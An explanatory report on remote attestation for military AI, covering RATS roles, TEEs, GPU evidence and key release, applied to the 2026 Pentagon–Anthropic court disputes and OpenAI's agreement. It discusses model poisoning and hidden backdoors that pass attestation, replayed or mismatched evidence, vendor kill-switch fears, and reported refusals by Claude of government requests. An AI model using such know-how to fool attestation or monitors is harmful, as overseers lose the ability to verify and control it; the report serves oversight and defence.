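# Remote attestation for military AI: proving which model, safeguards and hardware are in use

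## What is remote attestation, and who would want it from a military AI system?

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. The distant party compares the evidence with a record of what the machine should be running, then decides whether to trust it with a network connection, a decryption key or a command. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary. It is an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical specifications. Its everyday examples include a bank whose computers refuse to transact with a machine that is not in a known good state, and a healthcare system that withholds patient records from such a machine.

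Armed forces now run commercial AI models on computers that their commanders never see. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gets it through other firms' platforms. An officer can look in a log to see which version is answering and whether its filters are on, but the log comes from the same software the officer is trying to check.

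Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an operator's own log of an AI system to the log an aircraft's crew writes. The operator's log can be complete and carry a valid signature even if somebody has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Attestation aims for the same independence by taking its evidence from hardware that the operator cannot rewrite.

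### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A cryptographic hash is a short number, commonly 256 bits long, that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A checker can therefore recognise a model of several hundred gigabytes from 64 characters, without holding a copy. In attestation, the hash of software, configuration or model files is called a measurement, and the approved hash is called the reference value.

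However, a hash doesn't show who sent it, because anyone can copy the right number from a document and send it. A digital signature ties the number to a sender. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the message was signed with the private key, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

The private key has to be kept somewhere the host cannot reach. Bursell (2025), in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, describes a customer who does not trust a host and asks it to run a program in a protected environment. If the host replies that it has done so, the customer is no better off, because the reply comes from the party they distrust.

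Chip makers offer such a place in the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter by ordinary means. Data in that memory stays encrypted except on the chip. Running workloads inside TEEs is called confidential computing. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish two benefits a TEE can provide. Integrity means that an output came from the stated program and input. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot see the program, the input or whatever else the designer chose to hide. A military user may care mostly about integrity, and a company guarding its model mostly about confidentiality.

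Remote attestation starts from a root of trust, the component on which all later proofs depend. It is usually a key fused into a chip at manufacture. In the layered start-up that Birkholz and colleagues describe, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) before running it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the read-only code, which is part of the root of trust. A checker accepts the root of trust on the manufacturer's word. As Sokolov acknowledges, attestation therefore still requires trust, but moves it to the hardware vendor and the checker.

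### One attestation from start to finish

A server in a military data centre might hold an encrypted model and need the key to decrypt it. RFC 9334 divides the work of remote attestation among several roles, and one organisation may fill more than one.

| Role | Task | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | A service that the force's security office runs |
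| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The computer that holds the key |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The office that tested and approved the model |

The verifier first sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could record a good answer, change the software and keep replaying the recorded answer.

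The server's measurements have been accumulating since it started. In a common design, each stage hashes the next one before running it and folds the result into a protected register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A program that loads later cannot remove an entry without restarting the machine.

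Next, the chip signs. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a proposal for public agencies that use language models to help score funding applications, writes the evidence as

Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp)

where M is the measurement and the double bars join the items into one message. Since a single signature covers the whole message, nobody can attach an old measurement to a new nonce.

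The verifier then makes three checks. The signature must trace back, through the manufacturer's certificates, to a genuine chip. The measurement must match the reference value. The nonce must be the one the verifier just sent. Sokolov tested these checks on a software simulation of a trusted platform module, a security chip that stores measurements. An unaltered system with a fresh nonce passed. When he changed the value representing the model, the signature remained valid but the measurement no longer matched. A replayed answer failed because its nonce was out of date. The trial confirms the protocol's logic, but it does not show how hard a real chip is to fool, because the simulation has no hardware root of trust.

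Finally, the verifier reports its result to the computer that holds the key, which applies its own policy. That policy might also require, for example, that the server be on a list of machines the force owns. If the policy is met, the computer releases the key and the model can run. This step, called key release, is one of the standard uses in RFC 9334, which gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to stop even its own customers from inspecting the model inside a device they have bought.

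The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport" arrangement, the attester collects the result from the verifier and presents it to any relying party. In the "background-check" arrangement, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which returns the result.

By either route, the evidence describes the machine at one moment. A correct nonce shows that the chip signed after the challenge was sent, but the signed hashes may date from the last start-up, and the machine's state may change a second after signing. Relying parties therefore limit how old a result may be and request a new one when it expires.

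### The environment, the model and the policy layer

What a measurement proves depends on what was measured, and a military AI system has three parts worth measuring. The computing environment consists of the chip, its firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model. The model is a set of weights, the numbers that training produced. The policy layer is the software and settings that restrict the model's use: filters, tool permissions, user roles, human approval steps and logs.

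Evidence about the environment does not prove which model is running. Start-up measurements typically cover the software that boots the machine, while the model's weights load later, as data. Sokolov notes that to prove which model version is running, engineers must include a measurement of the model file in the attested state, and that not all deployments do this today. Large models also run mostly on graphics processors, which need their own attestation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy for governing the identities of AI systems, similarly concludes that governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, requires attestation of what an agent can do as well as verification of its hardware.

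Evidence about the policy layer can also fail to identify the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a given guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, ran before a reply went out. The TEE measures the guardrail, then loads the developer's agent as a secret input that it does not measure. In the paper's trials, the language model behind the agent, GPT-5.1, ran on other computers and answered over the network, so a user could confirm all the guardrail's code and still have no hardware evidence of which model had replied.

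A hash of the weights covers only the restrictions that training put into them. According to the district court's description, Anthropic restricts Claude at several levels. Training shapes how Claude responds, and a matching hash would show that the weights carrying that training are in place. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, also operates with a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene. If the monitor runs as separate software, it needs its own measurement. The usage policy, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, is a contract term. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it, and no hash would show that a user had obeyed it.

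For grant evaluation, Bicakci proposes listing separate hashes for the model, the prompt template, the scoring rubric and the software that runs them. A substituted model then fails the comparison even if every other component matches. A military version could add the filter settings and the list of permitted tools. Attestation would still only identify the components. Other tests would have to assess their quality, because a badly trained model passes attestation once it has been approved.

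### Who would ask for proof

An armed force that uses a model has to worry that somebody has tampered with it. In a memorandum of March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The district court found that the record did not support this. Undisputed evidence showed that once Anthropic has supplied the model, it cannot access, change or shut down the deployed copy. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under a different statute. The majority pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic encodes in Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users requested. It wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" manipulation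 of the model's design, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

A matching attestation measurement would show that the model in use is the one the force tested, and that neither the vendor nor an enemy intruder had replaced it since. It could not reveal a restriction or hidden flaw that was already in the weights when the force tested the model.

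Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so vendors worry about theft. They can reduce that risk by releasing the decryption key only to a TEE that has passed attestation. They may also want to know that the customer has not removed the safeguards. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the model runs only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates, and that the company can "independently verify" that its red lines are not crossed. Anthropic, however, cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Attestation might in principle give such a vendor some assurance about the safeguards without showing it the customer's prompts.

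Cloud operators matter here mainly as a threat to others. Bicakci's list of threats includes an operator who reads the weights through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. A TEE encrypts its memory to prevent this, although an attacker may still infer secrets from timing or power use. An honest operator presumably has its own reason to want attestation, since evidence that its staff could not read the workload would help clear it after a leak. Sometimes the operator is also the endorser. Jin and colleagues ran their guardrail in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, whose certificates lead back to Amazon, so their proof is of little use to anyone who distrusts Amazon.

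Before an ally in a shared operation passes intelligence to its partner's AI system, it might ask for evidence that the system will protect the data, which is another of the standard uses in RFC 9334. If its own troops will act on the system's output, the ally would also have reason to ask whether the partner is running the version both countries tested, under the rules both accepted.

A state worries about what a rival's weapons may do when no person is deciding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may want to prove to each other that their drones keep a human in the loop or respect certain laws of war. Such assurances might matter most for preventing accidental escalation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), on the same proposed hardware, lists verifying claims about how military systems are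 configured among the hardware's more speculative uses.

### The same evidence in two capitals

Suppose the server in the earlier example returns evidence that passes every check: the chip is genuine, the software is approved, and the hash of the weights matches the reference value. The armed force has good reason to accept this evidence, because it ran its own tests on the model with that hash, trusts the manufacturer's keys, and keeps the server in its own building.

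A rival state could receive the same message and verify the same signature, but the reference value would be a 64-character string standing for a model it has never examined. The signing key may come from a manufacturer subject to the other government's laws. The other government also holds the server, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible; a verifier may reasonably trust machines on its own premises and refuse those that others own. The message also contains no information about servers that sent no evidence.

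## What did the 2026 disputes between the Pentagon and AI companies leave unproven?

In 2026 two federal courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with the copies of Claude that the US military was using. The Pentagon had warned that the company might switch the model off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not. The copies ran on classified networks, which outsiders cannot inspect, and the judges had only the two sides' documents and sworn statements. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon the same week Anthropic's talks collapsed, and OpenAI's assurances about safeguards are just as hard for an outsider to check.

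### From contract talks to a designation

Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and the Pentagon worked under it without complaint until late 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

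Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, objected in principle to a supplier setting such limits. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

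Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the technical case in a four-page memorandum. He claimed that the company could disable Claude, and warned of "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also gave reasons to distrust the company. He later declared that in December Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned, in a conversation with a software vendor, the use of Claude in a military operation. The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

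### The claim that the government dropped

Anthropic answered the memorandum with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who stated that a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade on its own. Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test before approving it. The testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, adds that the company cannot see how the military uses Claude on classified systems and can influence the model only before deployment.

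The government then changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They said the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version with unwanted behaviour hidden in it.

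On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and that one of the two designations was unlawful. The district court noted that the Pentagon had audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious intrusions and did not claim to have found any. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

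The government had every reason to contradict Anthropic's declarations and did not, which is good evidence that the company had no kill switch. But the declarations are the company's own account, and the court accepted them because nobody rebutted them. The Pentagon could have tested part of that account directly. If its security office had recorded a hash of the weights when it accepted the model, a fresh attestation from the server would have shown whether they had changed, which would have addressed both drift and secret alteration. Both statutes allow an exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Judge Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any. Attestation under the Pentagon's own control was an obvious candidate, at least against tampering.

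Attestation would have done much less about poisoning, since a model poisoned before approval passes every later check. Only testing could find the hidden behaviour, and testers can try only a small share of the prompts a model may receive. The Pentagon's worry about future versions was therefore reasonable, but it applied to every supplier, and nothing in the record explained why the existing tests were too weak for Anthropic in particular.

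### Why the D.C. Circuit reached a different result

The challenge to the second designation went directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. When the judges refused in April to suspend the designation, they asked the parties to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. The law firm Jones Walker points out that the same question arises for every vendor.

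Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that by the time of the decision on 25 September, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once it was deployed. The majority held, by two votes to one, that the company's influence before deployment was enough to justify the designation, because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, in a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

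The majority also relied on past refusals. In the California case, the government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. The district court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. The D.C. Circuit gave such refusals more weight, and said the dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

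The rulings differ largely because the statutes are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. ETV Bharat reports that Katsas concluded the second definition depends on what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly is not the kind of risk the law addresses, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

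America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a serious case for the majority's approach. In a brief supporting the government, which the piece summarizes, the think tank argued that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A unit whose software rejects a command in combat is in the same danger whatever the supplier's motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects that the same reasoning might apply to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills.

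On this reading of the law, proof that the deployed model was unchanged would not have helped Anthropic. The restrictions that troubled the majority were openly built into the weights when the Pentagon accepted them, so the reference value would have included them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep identifying direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. A contractor can do that only if it knows which model each product it buys uses.

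### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had refused, and published three red lines ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so a later policy change would not loosen it. An amendment of 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such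 as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

OpenAI relies more on the technical arrangement than on these clauses. It supplies the model only through the cloud, not on edge devices, where a model could control a weapon directly. It runs the "safety stack" itself, including classifiers, which are programs that sort prompts or answers into permitted and forbidden kinds. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the military users. OpenAI says these measures let it verify independently that its red lines are respected. It also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

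OpenAI has more continuing control over its deployed system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, because it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and can update the classifiers while the military is using the model. If the Pentagon's main worry had been a vendor's ability to interfere during an operation, this arrangement should have troubled it more than Anthropic's did. The companies differed chiefly over the contract term, and the D.C. Circuit said Anthropic was excluded because it refused that term.

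It is unclear how much OpenAI can verify. A classifier can examine only the text that passes through it. An officer might ask the model to find patterns in a set of phone records, and the request might not show whether the phones belong to Americans or what the officer will do with the answer. Cleared staff may know more about the context, but they can hardly publish it. According to the district court, Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He was a competitor writing on the night his own company lost its government business, and outsiders cannot check his remark any more than they can check OpenAI's assurance.

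### The contract records

Some of the paperwork became public in September. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Most of the pages concern the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". One contract covers OpenAI's later deployment on classified networks.

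An amendment dated 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combat commands and other "warfighting support settings", which matches the company's public account of cleared staff. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might explain who checks the red lines and with what evidence, but the government blacked out all of it. The documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release those companies' classified-network contracts.

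Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. Both the Pentagon and OpenAI replied that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that its tools refuse uses that cross the red lines and that the signed agreement includes the same restrictions. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, which its article discloses.)

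The denial may well be accurate, but a reader without the final contract cannot confirm it. Even the full contract would not show how the model behaves. A developer can reduce refusals by retraining the weights or loosening a filter. An auditor could detect either change by comparing hashes of OpenAI's model and filters from before and after, but would have to run both versions on the same requests to learn whether the model now refused less.

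Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and called for independent assessment. The Pentagon may not be able to provide it. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor proprietary systems, and reports that the department has sharply cut its central testing of major weapons systems. Both points weaken one of Anthropic's better arguments, that the military can test each model before accepting it, and any attestation that relies on those tests.

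### Other vendors and military versions

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. The German broadcaster DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle and quotes the announcement's phrase "lawful operational use". One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

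Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence system built by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Maven's users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on any single model, because the industry's leader changes every month, or perhaps every week. This is a sound argument for using several suppliers, and it would hold even without the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

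Having several suppliers also makes it harder to know what is running. A security office needs one reference value for the weights of a single approved model, but when several vendors each issue new versions, it needs a current list and a way to tell which version produced a given answer. GenAI.mil, which serves unclassified work, now also offers frontier models tuned for government use, so an outside researcher who has tested ChatGPT cannot assume that an officer on GenAI.mil is using the same model. If the tuning altered the weights, the tuned models' hashes will not match those of the commercial versions, and safety tests on the public model may not hold for the military one.

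### What Anthropic did not know about the Minab strike

On the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". The military could still use the model because the phase-out had only begun. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Amodei in June whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the Minab strike, and he said he did not know.

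His answer fits what the company told the courts. A vendor that cannot see prompts cannot interfere with an operation because of what they contain, and the Pentagon wanted that protection. But unless somebody tells it, the vendor also cannot find out whether its model helped to select a target or whether a customer has crossed a red line.

Attestation could supply only part of the answer. Evidence saved from that day might show that a particular version of Claude was loaded on a particular server. To connect the model with the strike, an investigator would also need protected logs of the prompts and answers, and testimony from the officers who read them. The Pentagon would hold all of this and could decide whether Anthropic or anyone else saw it.

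### Which claims could a verifier check?

The table lists each side's main claims, restated as things a verifier might try to confirm. It assumes that the Pentagon's servers support attestation and that the measurements cover the weights and safety software as well as the start-up code.

| Claim in the dispute | Statement to check | Could attestation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the deployed model is static | These weights have not changed since acceptance | Yes, if a fresh measurement matches the hash recorded at acceptance |
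| Anthropic: there is no back door or kill switch | Nobody outside can reach or stop this system | In part. It can show that the software is the version reviewers examined, but they must have found any hidden access, and someone must check the network |
| Pentagon: the vendor might slip in an altered version | No unapproved version can run on these servers | Largely, if the Pentagon keeps the reference values and releases the decryption key only on a match |
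| Pentagon: a new version might be poisoned | These weights contain no hidden behaviour | No. This depends on testing before approval |
| Pentagon: the model might refuse in the middle of an operation | The model will carry out this task | No. A trained refusal is part of the approved weights |
| OpenAI: deployment is in the cloud only | The model can be decrypted only on these listed servers | Largely, through key release, unless someone already has an unencrypted copy |
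| OpenAI: its safety stack is running | This version of the classifiers is active on this server | Yes, in principle, if engineers measure the classifiers and their settings |
| OpenAI: nobody crosses the red lines | No one uses the system for domestic surveillance | No. This depends on whose data it is and what people do with the answers |
| Pentagon: it uses AI only for lawful purposes | This use is lawful | No. This is a legal judgement about facts outside the computer |

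Attestation best supports claims about files and programs, which the parties had largely stopped contesting by the summer. The government did not rebut Anthropic's statement in California that its weights were static, and it no longer argued that the company could access a deployed model. The parties still disagreed about how a model would behave in untested situations and what officials would do with one that did whatever they asked.

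Even so, an early answer on the narrower claims would have been useful. In his memorandum, Michael gave the danger of a mid-operation shutdown as a main reason for excluding a supplier that the Pentagon was using in wartime. Checking the weights and reviewing the server's network connections could have removed most of that fear before the designation. The two sides would then have started with their actual disagreement, which was over whether a supplier may refuse certain uses of its model.

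Even perfect hardware would not make the last row of the table provable. If two analysts sent the same request to the same server, but only one had legal authority to search the records, the chip would sign identical measurements for both.

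## How does a data centre prove what hardware and software is running a model?

On a classified network, attestation takes extra work, because chip makers provide part of the check through online services that the network cannot reach.

A military might run an AI model on a server in an air-gapped data centre, with no connection to the public internet. In this example, the server has two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA B200 graphics processors (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a similar machine. An AI company has supplied its model as encrypted files, and the server does not yet have the key.

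### From power-on to a signed report

When staff first switch the server on, its firmware creates a file that identifies the processors. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data-centre operators, Intel uses this file to check that the chips are genuine, then issues a certificate for the machine. At an air-gapped site, staff copy the file to a computer with internet access and bring the certificate back. They have to register the machine again if they add or swap a processor.

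The model will run inside a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system and memory that the processor encrypts. Intel's version of this TEE is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The server's main operating system starts the virtual machine but cannot read its memory. During start-up, the processor measures the virtual machine's firmware to begin the chain of hashes.

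The virtual machine then requests a report of these measurements from the processor and supplies the verifier's nonce to include in the report. It passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program in a separate TEE on the same server. The Quoting Enclave confirms that the report came from this server and signs it with a key that traces back to Intel. Intel calls the signed report a quote.

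On an AMD server, the root of trust is a security processor inside the chip, and a key fused into the hardware signs the report, according to *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). The framework is a draft for public comment from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary.

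A genuine chip can produce a valid signature while running old firmware with known flaws, so the verifier sets a minimum firmware version. It also rejects a machine with debugging switched on, because debugging tools could expose the protected memory.

### Adding the graphics processors

The quote does not cover the GPUs. They sign their own evidence, and NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each one at manufacture.

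*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the check works on NVIDIA's earlier Hopper chips. Software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, a number used only once. The GPU returns its measurements, signed with a key it created at start-up, along with certificates that link this key to the chip's permanent identity and to NVIDIA. The verifier confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates, then compares every measurement with the reference values for that exact driver and firmware. A GPU passes only if it is in confidential computing mode, in which it encrypts its traffic with the main processor and keeps the host out of its protected memory.

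Two genuine reports do not prove that the chips are working together, because a dishonest operator might combine a quote from one machine with an old report from a GPU in another. To prevent this, Spina and colleagues propose deriving both nonces from the same inputs, such as the verifier's random number and a hash of the server's public key. The verifier can recalculate the GPU's nonce and confirm that both chips answered the same request. The approved software in the virtual machine also sets up an encrypted session with each GPU, so the weights go only to a chip that holds the session's keys.

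*C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on server clusters, combines evidence from the GPU and the main processor into one report, with the main processor as the trust anchor. Intel describes the same dependence in the documentation for its verification service, where the main processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that flows to it. If the main processor fails its check, even a flawless GPU report provides very little assurance.

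Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes another possible design, in which only the accelerator can decrypt the model and the main processor passes along data it cannot read. This would leave fewer components to trust than current NVIDIA systems, which need a trusted execution environment (TEE) on both the main processor and the accelerator.

### Releasing the key

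NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the virtual machine uses the evidence to get the key to the weights. Once the evidence is ready, the virtual machine sends it to a key broker, which has an attestation service check it. If everything matches, the broker returns a token, which the virtual machine uses to request the key. The broker then delivers the key into the protected memory, where the software decrypts the weights.

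On a classified network, the broker and the attestation service would run on other machines inside the same network. In tests by Schambach and colleagues, attesting the processor and GPU together took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. That figure excludes network delays, because the verifier ran on the same server and Intel's data was already stored locally. The tests also skipped a signature check, because the processors were pre-production models, and ignored GPU measurements that the software did not recognise.

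Loading the weights takes longer with confidential computing, because the main processor has to encrypt everything it sends to a GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured these transfers at 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second in two tests, compared with 51.6 without confidential computing. At those speeds, loading 100 gigabytes onto a GPU would take between 10 and 30 seconds instead of two. The delay occurs only at start-up, since the weights then stay in the GPU's memory.

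Decryption can also show whether anyone has altered the model. Hashing more than 100 gigabytes at every start would cause long delays, so Spina and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption. The encrypted file carries a check value that the software recomputes as it decrypts, and decryption fails if even one bit has changed. Spina and colleagues consider this as strong as hashing the file at start-up and advise recording the resulting digest as evidence.

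That is true only if the verifier trusts whoever encrypted the file. A vendor with the encryption key could encrypt a different model, and it would decrypt without error. So an armed force still needs either a signature on the model's files or its own hash of the weights, taken at acceptance, to compare with the digest.

In military use, whoever runs the key broker can stop the model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* has the model provider define the conditions for releasing the key and a separate key-release authority apply them. If the vendor ran the broker, it could refuse the key the next time the server restarted, which is close to the interference that the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. If the armed force runs it, the vendor has to rely on the force's administrators not to approve software that copies the weights out. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among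 the threats that its design does not stop. The two sides could share control by requiring both to sign any change in the release conditions but letting the force handle routine releases alone. The vendor could then block a suspicious new software image but not a restart.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND, a US research organisation, which advises using confidential computing for models that states might try to steal. RAND's conditions include a trusted execution environment that resists physical attack and runs audited, signed code. NVIDIA's design does not protect against physical attack, so its chips alone do not meet these conditions.

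Once the weights are loaded, the server can take its first prompt. Before sending it, the officer's computer checks that the attestation evidence contains a hash of the public key on the other end of its encrypted connection. A match shows that the connection ends inside the attested machine. This does not work if equipment on the way decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, as many load balancers do. Spina and colleagues recommend load balancers that pass the encrypted connection through without decrypting it.

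### Verification without the chip maker's online service

A verifier can check the signature on a quote without contacting Intel, but it needs current information about the chip, including which firmware versions Intel considers secure and which certificates Intel has revoked. Intel publishes this data online but does not let production systems fetch it for every check, so even connected data centres keep a local copy. An air-gapped data centre differs mainly in how it gets that copy.

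Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes the manual method. An administrator exports a list of the registered servers to a file, carries it to a computer with internet access, and downloads the certificates and verification data from Intel. The administrator then brings them back and loads them into the local store. The verification data expires 30 days after download, so someone has to repeat this at least every 30 days.

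Between deliveries, the verifier has no data on new flaws or newly revoked certificates, so it could keep accepting a chip for up to 30 days after Intel has revoked its certificate. If a delivery is late, the security office must either refuse every server or accept expired data. Both are possible because Intel lets whoever runs the verifier choose which checks to apply. A force would do better to decide between them before the first missed delivery, when no operation depends on the decision.

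After Intel announces a serious flaw, the monthly delivery is not enough. An offline site needs fresh verification data and new certificates for every affected server. Intel cannot issue all of a server's certificates until the server has the necessary patch, so administrators may have to patch it and then repeat the trip.

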